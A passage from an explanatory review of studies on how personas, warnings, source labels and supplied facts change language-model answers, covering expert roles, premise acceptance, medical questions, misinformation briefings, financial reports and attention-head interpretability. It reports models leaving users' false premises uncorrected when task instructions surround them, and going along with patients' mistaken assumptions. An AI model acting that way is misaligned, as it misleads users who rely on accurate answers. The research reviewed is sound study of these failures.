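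Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, come closer to that comparison. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. The tasks included TruthfulQA, 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro and several kinds of mathematics. Besides expert roles, they used irrelevant ones that gave the model only a name or a favourite colour.

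Giving the model an expert role significantly harmed its accuracy on 0% to 22% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. The role of an expert in a fairly narrow field, such as abstract algebra, improved its accuracy on 37% of tasks and significantly harmed it on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse with the role of an expert in a very narrow field, which harmed its accuracy on 22% of tasks and improved it on 11%.

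The gains were small and grew by about 0.8 percentage points with each level of specialisation, from "math" to "real analysis" to "properties of the ceiling function". This is the best evidence that a well-matched role can help. But another model wrote the role after reading the question, so "expert in the properties of the ceiling function" also reveals which piece of mathematics the question needs. Naming the topic without assigning a role might work just as well, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test that.

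Differences in how the two studies wrote their expert roles could explain why one found mostly harm and the other mostly found none. Hu and colleagues designed their experts for the broad categories of another benchmark, and a "humanities" expert doesn't closely match a question about contract law. Even their shortest roles came from a procedure for generating expert descriptions, whereas *Principled Personas* used a single plain sentence. In both studies, an ordinary expert role changed factual accuracy by a few points at most, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the model and the wording.

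### Names, colours and adjectives

Telling a model irrelevant details about who it is, such as its name or favourite colour, can make its answers less accurate. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, these details significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were nearly 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so they overstate how often a given name or colour lowers accuracy. But accuracy also fell significantly in a regression that pooled all the names and colours. The estimated loss from a favourite colour was larger than the loss from telling the model that it had only a middle-school education.

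Larger models weren't reliably steadier. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect the quality of their answers. This reduced the harm in the two largest models but tended to make it worse in smaller ones.

People often add an approving adjective to a role, as in "a rigorous scholar". *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured the average effect of 100 common adjectives on MMLU accuracy in five models. "Academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o mini, both OpenAI models. But it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, or about two questions in a test of 285. When Malmqvist moved the word into an expert role, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points. These effects are too small and too dependent on the word's position to justify recommending any adjective.

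### Answers that sound more expert

Roles have clearer effects on the form of an answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* compares GPT-4o mini's answers under different prompts, using 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 with no information about which prompt had produced them. In the table, a "selected role" is one of 38 detailed expert prompts, chosen automatically to suit the question.

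| Quality | No role | General expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The selected roles made answers longer and more technical. They raised the average score slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40, on the 850 advice questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain. They lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 on the 284 conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. An expert's caution can help a patient with chest pain, but someone who wants to understand interest rates mostly needs a clear explanation.

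The accuracy scores may be unreliable because a model graded the answers without an answer key. Specialist terms could make a wrong answer look more credible to the grader, and the depth score may partly reflect vocabulary. Even so, the extra depth didn't come with a higher accuracy score.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers out of ten. Expert roles raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from text, but lowered them for coding, maths and the humanities. They say the science role added no factual knowledge and moved answers towards the structured format that the grader expected. They attribute the lower scores to those tasks' dependence on knowledge from early training, but this doesn't fully explain the results. Science questions also depend on such knowledge, and reasoning improved while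 maths got slightly worse.

Roles had a larger effect on whether a model refused harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of such requests, a "Safety Monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

### Why a role takes away more easily than it adds

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same effect on ordinary exam questions. When Basil and colleagues gave it an expert role from the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question (about 42%). Most refusals cited a lack of relevant expertise. The physics it had learned was still in its weights, but one sentence about its role stopped it from using that knowledge in those trials.

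With the low-knowledge roles, the models still answered, but sometimes less accurately. On GPQA Diamond, all three roles significantly reduced o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role reduced GPT-4o's. However, the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points, which is hard to explain except as chance or a quirk.

The toddler result is reasonable, because a user who asks for a four-year-old who believes the moon is made of cheese should expect wrong answers about chemistry. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count it as a success when accuracy rises and falls with the education level of the role. The largest Llama and Gemma models achieved this on more than half of the tasks. The smaller models and the Qwen models mostly didn't, so their accuracy didn't reliably fall when they played an uneducated person.

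The asymmetry follows from the model's accuracy without a role. Suppose a model's stored knowledge is enough to answer a share $k$ of the questions correctly, and with no role it answers a share $b$ correctly. If a role adds no knowledge, it can raise accuracy by at most $k - b$ but lower it by as much as $b$. Developers train chat models to give the best answer they can without a special prompt, so $b$ should be close to $k$. Giving the model an expert role therefore tells it to do what it already does, unlike giving it a toddler role.

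This account also explains why roles helped in some earlier cases. Alpaca gave true answers to 31.7% of the TruthfulQA questions but could reach 58.0% after training that taught it few relevant facts, so it was capable of much more accurate answers than it gave by default. GPT-3.5 could join the last letters of words if it worked step by step, but by default it didn't. In both cases, the right prompt had room to improve the answers. As models come to write out their working by default, that room should shrink on puzzles like the letter task.

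Hu and colleagues tested two models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, these models improved in reasoning, coding and science under every role, and an expert role that matched the question's subject helped no more than a random role. Hu and colleagues think the extra text simply prompted more reasoning.

### False premises in routine requests

A model can also leave a false claim uncorrected even when it can identify the error. DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", and it responded that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same request came from a user who was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose in LaTeX (a typesetting format), limited to exactly what they had outlined, the model wrote about the 2008 launch as if it had happened.

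*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term correction suppression for cases where a model corrects a false premise presented alone but accepts it as fact when task instructions surround it. The study gave eight models 300 requests containing a false premise, first alone and then with task instructions. The suppression rate, the share of premises that showed this pattern, ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.0%.

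These rates overstate how often a model fails to correct a premise in a single conversation. Each premise appeared in up to ten framings and counted as suppressed if the model left it uncorrected in just one. In a separate test with one set of additions at a time, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises under full task framing. For three of the six models in this test, the table shows the percentage of premises accepted without any hedging. It also shows the average increase across all six.

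| Added to the request | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | |
| Who the user is and why they ask | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Request for brevity | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | +2.2 |
| Output format | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Writing style | 9.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 | +6.1 |
| Length limit | 17.7 | 9.0 | 0.0 | +8.9 |
| Instruction to add nothing extra | 14.3 | 12.0 | 1.4 | +10.1 |
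| Full task framing | 58.3 | 30.0 | 4.0 | +32.6 |

Chen and colleagues list role statements among the causes of suppression, but theirs describe the user ("I'm a grad student"), not the model. Those statements did almost nothing by themselves, and nearly all of the effect came from instructions about the form and scope of the answer. The experiment is weak evidence about role framing, but it shows how easily a prompt can make a model withhold knowledge, even when the prompt contains no claims about the facts. Giving the model a role might have the same effect if the role implies such instructions. A copywriter, for instance, delivers the text the client ordered without notes on its accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't test such roles.

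Some of the suppression comes from following instructions, since a user who asks for nothing extra has in a sense asked for no corrections. But lack of space can't be the main reason in every model. With a limit of 3,000 words, which leaves ample room for a correction, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of the premises, up from 14.7% with no limit. GPT-5.1's rate was about the same with and without the limit.

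More explicit instructions had a stronger effect, up to a point. When the user asked for the claim to be stated as fact without caveats, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97.3% of the premises and GPT-5.1 accepted 90.0%. When the user also told the models to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, the rates fell to 75.3% and 38.0%. Chen and colleagues think this wording triggers the models' training to refuse unsafe requests, which also makes them correct the premises more often.

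In smaller models, an instruction to check facts helped only partly. Chen and colleagues collected 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted under task framing. With the instruction added to the system message, it corrected 20.5% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 39.6% of the same premises without the instruction and 38.1% with it.

The premises also vary in how much a model can know about them. Qwen3.5-9B most often accepted invented product versions (68.4%), such as a comparison between Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5. A model can't be sure that such a product doesn't exist, because it might have been released after the training data ended. The model accepted false attributions, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, much less often (28.2%).

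### Open questions, misconceptions and contested claims

A role could make a model more or less willing to correct its user without changing its score on an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark such as GPQA Diamond or MMLU. The questions on these benchmarks normally have sound premises and list the right answer among the options, and the model has no chance to volunteer a correction.

A multiple-choice question also removes a step where a role might matter, because the model doesn't have to come up with the answer itself. On an open question, the role of an astronomer might bring up an answer that the question alone wouldn't. The test of GPT-4o mini on open questions found that roles didn't improve accuracy, but it covered only one model, and another model graded the answers.

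The exam benchmarks are also a poor test of the truthful-persona hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a role should matter most where a false answer is popular, as with the myths in TruthfulQA. Few people on the internet argue for the wrong option in a PhD-level chemistry question, so there is no large group of untruthful writers for an expert role to steer the model away from. A fairer test would use open-ended questions about common misconceptions, give the model expert, neutral and low-knowledge roles, and have people check its answers against a key. *Principled Personas* included TruthfulQA among its 27 tasks, with a fact-checking expert as the role, but used the multiple-choice form.

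Answers about contested claims can't be reliably scored as true or false. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in the field accept, a definition that can't be applied where the experts disagree. Luz de Araujo and colleagues deliberately used only tasks with a clear right answer. On a question such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, "You are a labour economist" and "You are a small-business adviser" might produce different answers. An experimenter could measure the difference but couldn't say which role had brought the model closer to the truth.

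## Which works best when they are tested side by side?

Most of the experiments so far test one kind of added text, each with its own questions and models. A role that looks useless in one study might do better than a warning that looks strong in another if both were tested on the same questions. Four experiments from 2026 compare prompts more directly, because each tests several on the same items. Specific information did best with medical questions and fabricated news claims, while a role had a substantial effect with celebrity news and company reports.

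### Naming the errors in a patient's question

People who ask for medical advice often build a mistake into the question. For example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin stubs her toe, sees that it is red, assumes it has a splinter and asks how to take the splinter out. Even an accurate guide to removing splinters would be a bad answer, because she needs someone to examine the foot urgently.

Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum in which a verified clinician had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They tested five models on 100 of these questions, under four conditions:

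- the question alone;
- an instruction to identify any false or unsupported assumptions and then respond;
- a list of the actual false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply;
- five passages retrieved from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work.

The instruction is a kind of general warning, since it doesn't specify what is wrong. The list is closer to a specific fact, but it identifies errors without giving the right answers. A model told that the toe might not contain a splinter still has to work out what the woman should do.

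For each question, physicians wrote a test of whether an answer went along with the false assumption, such as "Do they recommend methods to remove a splinter?" GPT-5 applied these tests and agreed with the physicians on 93% of a sample. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that went along with the assumption, then in brackets the percentage that corrected at least one false assumption.

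| Model | Question alone | Instruction | List of errors | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 (88) | 72 (85) | 60 (100) | 67 (75) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 (78) | 55 (84) | 33 (99) | 49 (69) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74 (50) | 52 (43) | 39 (95) | 52 (43) |
| MedGemma-27B | 74 (71) | 67 (71) | 40 (98) | 43 (36) |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 (72) | 56 (67) | 49 (92) | 63 (67) |

The list did best in every model. On average, it reduced the share of answers that went along with the error by 28 percentage points, compared with 17 for the passages and 12 for the instruction. The comparison between the list and the instruction is the cleanest because both prompts required the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the other two didn't. The format alone could make an answer shorter and leave less room for the advice the patient asked for. Supplying the errors reduced the share by 16 points more than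 asking the model to find them.

Models' high correction rates with the list mean little, since a model could get them by repeating what it had just read. More surprisingly, models often corrected the error and then answered the question anyway. GPT-5 corrected a false assumption in all 100 answers and still went along with the patient's request in 60. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 made a correction when given only the question, and found that in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

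The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. It included an instruction to respond "with these assumptions in mind", but none to withhold what the patient had asked for. The test is also strict, because an answer counts as going along with the woman if it explains how to remove a splinter, even if it first includes advice to go to hospital. The experiment shows that naming an error is often not enough to change what a model recommends, but a prompt that also included instructions for dealing with the error might have worked much better.

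The passages made models less likely to go along with the error, but also less likely to correct it. MedGemma, Google's medical model, corrected errors half as often with the passages as without them. The prompt told the models to base their answers on the retrieved text and to acknowledge any gaps in it. A model could therefore avoid describing splinter removal because the passages didn't cover it, without detecting the error in the question.

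All 100 questions contained a false assumption, so the results don't show how often the same prompts would make a model reject a sound question. In a small initial check, Sambara and colleagues gave GPT-5 another 50 questions that clinicians had answered directly, and didn't see it redirect any of them unnecessarily.

### Teaching a model how misinformation persuades

A briefing on how false claims persuade people falls between a general warning and a specific fact, because it provides real information but none about the particular claim. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, built such a briefing from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. It describes 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and gives how common each is and which tend to occur together.

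The test used GPT-4o mini with 240 false claims and 40 true ones, all about events after the model's training data ended. The model rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7. The measure of success was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

| Briefing | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy prompt (asks the reader to consider whether claims are true) | 0.77 |
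| Reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false | 1.00 |
| Persuasion strategies | 1.61 |
| Persuasion strategies and the reminder | 2.06 |

The accuracy prompt, the closest of these to simply asking the model to be careful, had no effect. The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63, so the model didn't just rate every claim lower.

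However, under the two briefings that included strategies, the model also had to name the strategies it saw before giving a rating, and some of the gain may come from this extra step. In addition, the true claims came from news outlets and official sources, while GPT-4o wrote all the false ones. A model that learned to recognise GPT-4o's persuasive prose would do well on this test without being any better at spotting lies written by people.

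The comparison between the last two rows avoids both problems, because the claims and the naming step were the same. Adding the reminder widened the gap by 0.45 points. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strategies did harm on their own but helped when combined with the reminder. On claims for which Gemini reported having no factual basis for a judgement, the gap was 0.88 with no briefing, 0.44 with the strategies alone and 1.96 with the strategies and the reminder. With the strategies alone, Gemini trusted true claims less and false claims about as much as with no briefing. A detailed account of how misinformation works can therefore make a model distrust claims indiscriminately, unless the prompt also limits what the model should conclude from it.

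Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to 749 American adults, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened their gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics people said were unfamiliar (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. Participants' belief in true claims was almost identical under every briefing. People who received the strategies were less likely to finish the experiment (85% versus 92%), and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

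The experiment doesn't test the effect of roles, because GPT-4o mini answered as a simulated American adult under every briefing. The model also rated how believable a claim would seem to that person, which isn't quite the same as judging whether the claim was true.

### A fact-checker for celebrity news

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) reports the clearest success for a role. Four models classified news articles as real or fake from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of real hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake with either kind of story.

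Lai then tried four prompts to reduce these errors:

- a reminder that celebrity events are often verifiable through public records and official statements;
- an instruction to focus on an article's claims and not on its tone;
- both of these together;
- a role as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news.

In small pilot tests, only the role looked promising, and only for DeepSeek, even though the reminder addressed the models' actual mistake. In a sample of the models' explanations, the most common identifiable reason for rejecting a real story was that nobody could verify claims about a celebrity's private life.

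In the main test, giving DeepSeek the role corrected its verdict on 77 of 155 real stories it had called fake (49.7%). Lai then used 347 fake articles to check whether the role had just made DeepSeek more willing to call any story real. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of them without the role and 53.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The role therefore seems to have improved DeepSeek's judgement, but DeepSeek was still a poor fact-checker because it missed nearly half of the fake stories.

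The correction rate probably overstates the role's effect. Lai started with 249 errors, but 94 disappeared when DeepSeek received the same neutral prompt again, at a setting meant to make its answers repeatable. Lai excluded those 94, which removed many of the unstable cases. But some of the remaining 155 would probably have changed on another run with the neutral prompt, and the test had no such run for comparison. The test also began with stories the model had got wrong, so it measures corrections among real stories much better than new errors.

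DeepSeek's improvement may not generalise to other models. In a pilot test of GPT-5.2, the role corrected 3 of 33 errors and turned seven right answers into wrong ones. The pilot was too small to give a reliable rate, but it showed no sign of a similar improvement.

### The same company report, read by a short seller

In Lai's experiment, the role changed how a model judged a text it could read in full. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. Twelve models gave each report two scores from −1 (bad prospects) to +1 (good prospects). One was a neutral reading of the evidence, and the other could reflect the user's preferences. Every prompt instructed the models to keep the neutral score independent of the user, the persona and the role.

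The researchers compared three set-ups:

1. The model had an investor's role, and the role also shaped the search for relevant passages in the report.
2. The model had the same role, but a neutral search chose the passages, so every role read exactly the same text.
3. The model was a neutral analyst reading those same passages, and the prompt described a similar mindset as the user's profile.

In the first set-up, roles moved the neutral score by an average of 0.20 across the four pairs of roles and profiles with the strongest effects. The average ranged from 0.02 in Gemma-4-31B to 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. About 69% of the shift remained when every role read the same passages. Moving the mindset into the user's profile reduced the shift much further. For the strongest pair, a short seller (who profits when a share price falls) and a user worried about losses, the median reduction was 73%.

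The evidence hardly changed between the first two set-ups, so the 69% doesn't show that roles matter more than evidence. Each search returned eight passages from the same report. The overlap between roles was about 0.66, where 1 means identical sets, which is about six of the eight passages in common. Asaad and colleagues didn't test a real change of evidence, such as a report with a different profit figure.

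The comparison between role and user profile is better, but the two texts don't match in content. The short-seller role tells the model to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", while the matching profile describes a user who "weighs covenants, leverage, and adverse disclosures heavily". Some of the difference in results may come from the role being written as an order. A fairer pair would be "You are a short seller" and "The user is a short seller", similar to Kumar and Chopra's matched wordings for users and sources.

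Asaad and colleagues also stress that the neutral analyst's score is a point of comparison, not a correct answer. A short seller might notice real problems that the neutral analyst misses. The closest they come to testing accuracy is comparing the scores with later share prices. Over the following year, companies whose reports scored in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by an average of 2.96 percentage points across roles and models, but by only 0.08 points under the risk-manager role. These results don't include the neutral analyst, so they can't show whether any role improved the scores. The models may also have learned from their training data how some of these companies fared.

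### Recalling facts or judging evidence

These results suggest why roles rarely helped on exams. A role can't add a fact that the model lacks, but it can change how the model weighs the evidence in front of it. Unlike naming the capital of France, deciding whether a lawsuit outweighs a year of good sales requires a standard for comparing the two, and the role of "short seller" supplies one.

The finance results partly support this. The short-seller role lowered the neutral score in eleven of the twelve models and left the other unchanged. Random disturbance wouldn't push nearly all of them in the same direction. The risk-manager role was less consistent. Asaad and colleagues say that it shifted scores in the same direction in all twelve models, but their figures show that it raised scores in the two smallest Gemma models.

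The role may also change more answers about news because the model is nearly undecided more often there, even if recall and judgement don't differ. In the earlier illustration, a role with a weak effect changed answers only where the model was nearly undecided. If the model is nearly undecided on 2% of exam questions and 20% of news stories, the same role will change answers ten times as often on news. DeepSeek's unstable answers suggest that it was nearly undecided on many celebrity stories, though errors chosen from a single run will always include an unusually high number of such cases.

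The answer format alone could also explain some of the apparent contrast between company reports and exams. Even a small shift changes a score between −1 and +1, but it shows up on a multiple-choice test only if it changes the chosen option.

An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by choosing factual questions on which a model is nearly undecided and judgements on which it is confident. If a role changed many of the factual answers and few of the judgements, uncertainty would be the better explanation. If it changed the judgements but not the factual answers, the result would support the distinction between recall and judgement.

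Even then, the distinction would only identify where a role could have an effect. GPT-5.2 judged the same kind of story as DeepSeek but showed no clear gain from the role, and Gemma-4-31B barely responded to any of the four main investor roles. The playbook experiment also involved judgement, and information about persuasion made a large difference there without any change of role. Of the two experiments in which roles had a substantial effect, only Lai's has an answer key, so only it shows a role making judgements more accurate.

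### Does a stated answer win by definition?

An obvious objection to comparing a fact with a persona is that the fact can give away the answer. If the prompt contains "Saturn has 285 confirmed moons", a question about the number of moons tests whether the model can copy, while a persona has to improve the answer without supplying it. The fact is therefore bound to do better, and we can learn little about how language models work from the size of its advantage.

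Huang warns against ranking methods by numbers from separate studies, and two results in Huang's review illustrate the problem. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts and false premises, adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47.0 percentage points under the stricter marking. In a different system, labelling where each passage came from raised accuracy by 0.6 points overall. These gains aren't comparable because the search results often supplied missing answers, while the labels only described passages the model already had.

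The objection matters less for practical advice. Someone who wants a correct answer should supply the fact if they have it, even if that makes the comparison with other methods unfair. But a person who already knows the answer seldom needs to ask. Supplying evidence is more useful when someone has a relevant document, knows that a figure is out of date, or suspects a particular mistake, and still needs the model to work out the rest.

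*MedRedFlag* comes closest to testing such a case. Its list reduced the models' mistakes more than the instruction did, even though it didn't contain the right advice. But the list came from a clinician who had already identified the problem with the question, so its advantage over the instruction partly reflects expert work that a patient wouldn't have. Sambara and colleagues treat the list as an upper bound, not as a method anyone could deploy.

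### What a fair test would look like

None of the four experiments compares all four interventions, and none of them varies a source label.

| Experiment | Specific information | General instruction | Source label | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambara and colleagues | List of errors, passages | Look for false assumptions | Not varied | Not varied |
| Guo and colleagues | None about the claim | Accuracy prompt, reminder, strategy briefings | Not varied | Simulated adult throughout |
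| Lai | None beyond the article | Two reminders, pilot only | Not varied | Fact-checker |
| Asaad and colleagues | Nearly constant | Same in every prompt | Not varied | Nine investor roles |

A complete experiment would need claims that differ in how much of the answer they give away. It would also need a false version of each claim, because a method that makes a model believe everything would otherwise look excellent. For the question about Saturn, these six would do:

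| What the claim does | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| States an answer | Saturn has 285 confirmed moons. | Saturn has 146 confirmed moons. |
| Implies an answer | Astronomers have added 139 moons to the 146 that Saturn had. | Astronomers have added no moons to the 146 that Saturn had. |
| Rules out an answer | The figure of 146 moons is wrong. | The figure of 285 moons is wrong. |

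The claims in the last row, like the list in *MedRedFlag*, identify a mistake without supplying a replacement. If they also had a much larger effect than a role, copying couldn't explain the difference.

Each of the six claims would appear with and without a source label, making twelve versions. Two more conditions would contain no claim about the number of moons. One would use a sentence on an unrelated subject, and the other a relevant sentence that omits the answer, such as "Saturn's largest moon is Titan." The Titan sentence is needed because the persona "You are a planetary astronomer" also mentions the topic, and the topic alone might help the model produce the answer. Huang likewise recommends testing with correct passages, misleading ones and ones that omit the answer.

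Testing each of these 14 versions with and without a warning, and with and without a role, gives 56 conditions. Unrelated text of the same length would replace any missing warning, role or source label. Asking the question with nothing added would show how the filler itself affects the answers.

The combinations are important because an intervention could be weak alone and strong alongside another. A role might do nothing for a bare question but make the model more careful with a false document. Let $M$ be the log-probability margin in favour of the right answer, and let $T$, $N$, $W$ and $R$ equal 1 when the prompt contains a true claim, a false claim, a warning or a role, and 0 otherwise. A simple model of the results, leaving out the source labels and the interaction between warning and role, is

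$$M = \mu_q + aT - bN + wW + rR + (c_T T + c_N N)\,W + (d_T T + d_N N)\,R.$$

$\mu_q$ is the starting margin for question $q$. The term $a$ measures how much true claims help, and $b$ measures how much false claims hurt. The terms $w$ and $r$ are the effects of a warning and a role when there is no claim. A good warning would have a positive $c_N$ and a $c_T$ near zero, because it would protect against false claims without changing the effect of true ones. The terms $d_T$ and $d_N$ would show whether a role changes how a model uses the evidence it reads, as the company reports suggest. The experimenters should also count corrections and flips.

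The questions should include facts the model can recall, facts it can't recall and facts on which it gives different answers almost equally often, along with judgements with a reliable answer key. Some should test a consequence of the claim, such as whether Saturn has more than 200 moons. The experimenters should also write several versions of each role and warning, or the result may depend on one wording that happens to work well.

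Such a test would have to be large to be fair to roles, whose average effects on exams are small. If two prompts differ in whether they get the answer right on a share $D$ of the questions, and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,D}{\delta^2},$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $D$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 2 percentage points, that is about 2,000 questions. With only 100 questions and $D$ at 20%, an experiment can reliably detect differences of about 12.5 points or more. Claude's fall from 60% to 55% under the instruction in *MedRedFlag* is well below that, so it is weak evidence that the instruction helped Claude at all.

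With 2,000 questions and 56 conditions, each model would have to answer 112,000 prompts. Running each prompt several times would multiply that number, but a single run isn't enough because DeepSeek gave different answers to the same celebrity stories.

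## Where inside the model is the answer decided?

Comparing answers shows how much a prompt changes them, but not how. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can read every number the model computes between prompt and answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This work explains fairly well how small models come to answer with a fact from the prompt or a stored one. It partly explains how source labels work, and explains very little about roles.

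### Recalling an answer and copying one

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called its activations. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers often study, uses 768 numbers per token. The model then runs through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to the numbers at every token:

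$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the state of one token after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the attention heads add and $m^l$ is what the feed-forward network adds. Each attention head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and moves information from them to the current token. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, and earlier research links it to stored knowledge.

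After the last layer, the model turns the state of the final token into a score $s_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every word, so the log-probability margin between two answers is the difference between their scores, $M = s_1 - s_2$. Since each layer adds to the output of the one before, researchers can estimate how much each head contributed to that margin. These estimates can be misleading in the early layers.

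Suppose a prompt states that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can recall the stored answer:

1. Early layers add information about Poland to the state of the token "Poland".
2. Attention heads in later layers carry some of this information to the final token.
3. The score of "Warsaw" rises.

It can also copy the answer in the prompt:

1. Attention heads at the final token find the earlier passage with similar wording.
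2. They give most of their attention to the word that followed it, "London".
3. The score of "London" rises.

Recalling a stored fact and using information from the prompt can involve some of the same attention heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the final token when the model has to give that country's capital. One of them can't convert a country into its capital, and it is also active in tasks that need only information from the prompt.

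### Turning single heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for heads that favour one route over the other. They paired 248 countries and territories with wrong capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 384 heads, they measured how much each head favoured the stored capital over the one in the prompt.

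One head, which they call a memory head, pushed the model strongly towards the stored capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the capital in the prompt 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the stored capital 4% of the time, down from 43%. A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. Strengthening the head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%.

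The memory head was specialised in geography. The words it promoted most were largely place names and related terms, and the same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts about products, people and dates. On that set, the model gave both stored answers and answers from the prompt less often, and invalid answers more often. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head promotes knowledge of one subject rather than truth in general.

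In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model had to supply the next word. In 96% of such cases, GPT-2 small gave the false answer in the prompt (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple").

The two most important heads supporting the true answer attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues switched both off, the share of cases in which the true word won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. Adjusting three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. Closer attention to a false claim can therefore make a model less likely to repeat it.

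Models also produced the true word over the false one more often when the two were similar in meaning. In contrast, Wu and colleagues found that models given altered documents adopted false values more readily when those values were closer to the truth. The difference may come from the tasks, since finishing a repeated sentence depends less on whether the claim is plausible than answering a question from a document does.

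Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a fault in its data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts the model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was right for just 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. After the team removed the others, the main findings still held in both original models.

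These findings held less well for other models, subjects and prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, many heads each contributed a little to the true answer, with no small group to adjust. In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads didn't work on subjects that were rare in the original data, where more than half of the examples concerned vehicles or computers. The score of the false word also fell markedly when Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Much of the original effect therefore came from the model completing a sentence it had just seen. People who paste a fact into a prompt usually follow it with a question, so experiments with repeated sentences probably overstate how strongly the fact will influence the answer.

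### A direction for relying on the prompt

A property such as "this prompt contains a source note" may not correspond to any one head. Researchers therefore also look for activation directions, which are patterns across all the numbers in a token's state. They usually run the model on many prompts with the property and many without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length one gives a direction $v$.

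To test whether the direction affects answers, they can add it to the model's state $h$ or remove it. The formula for removal is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v,$$

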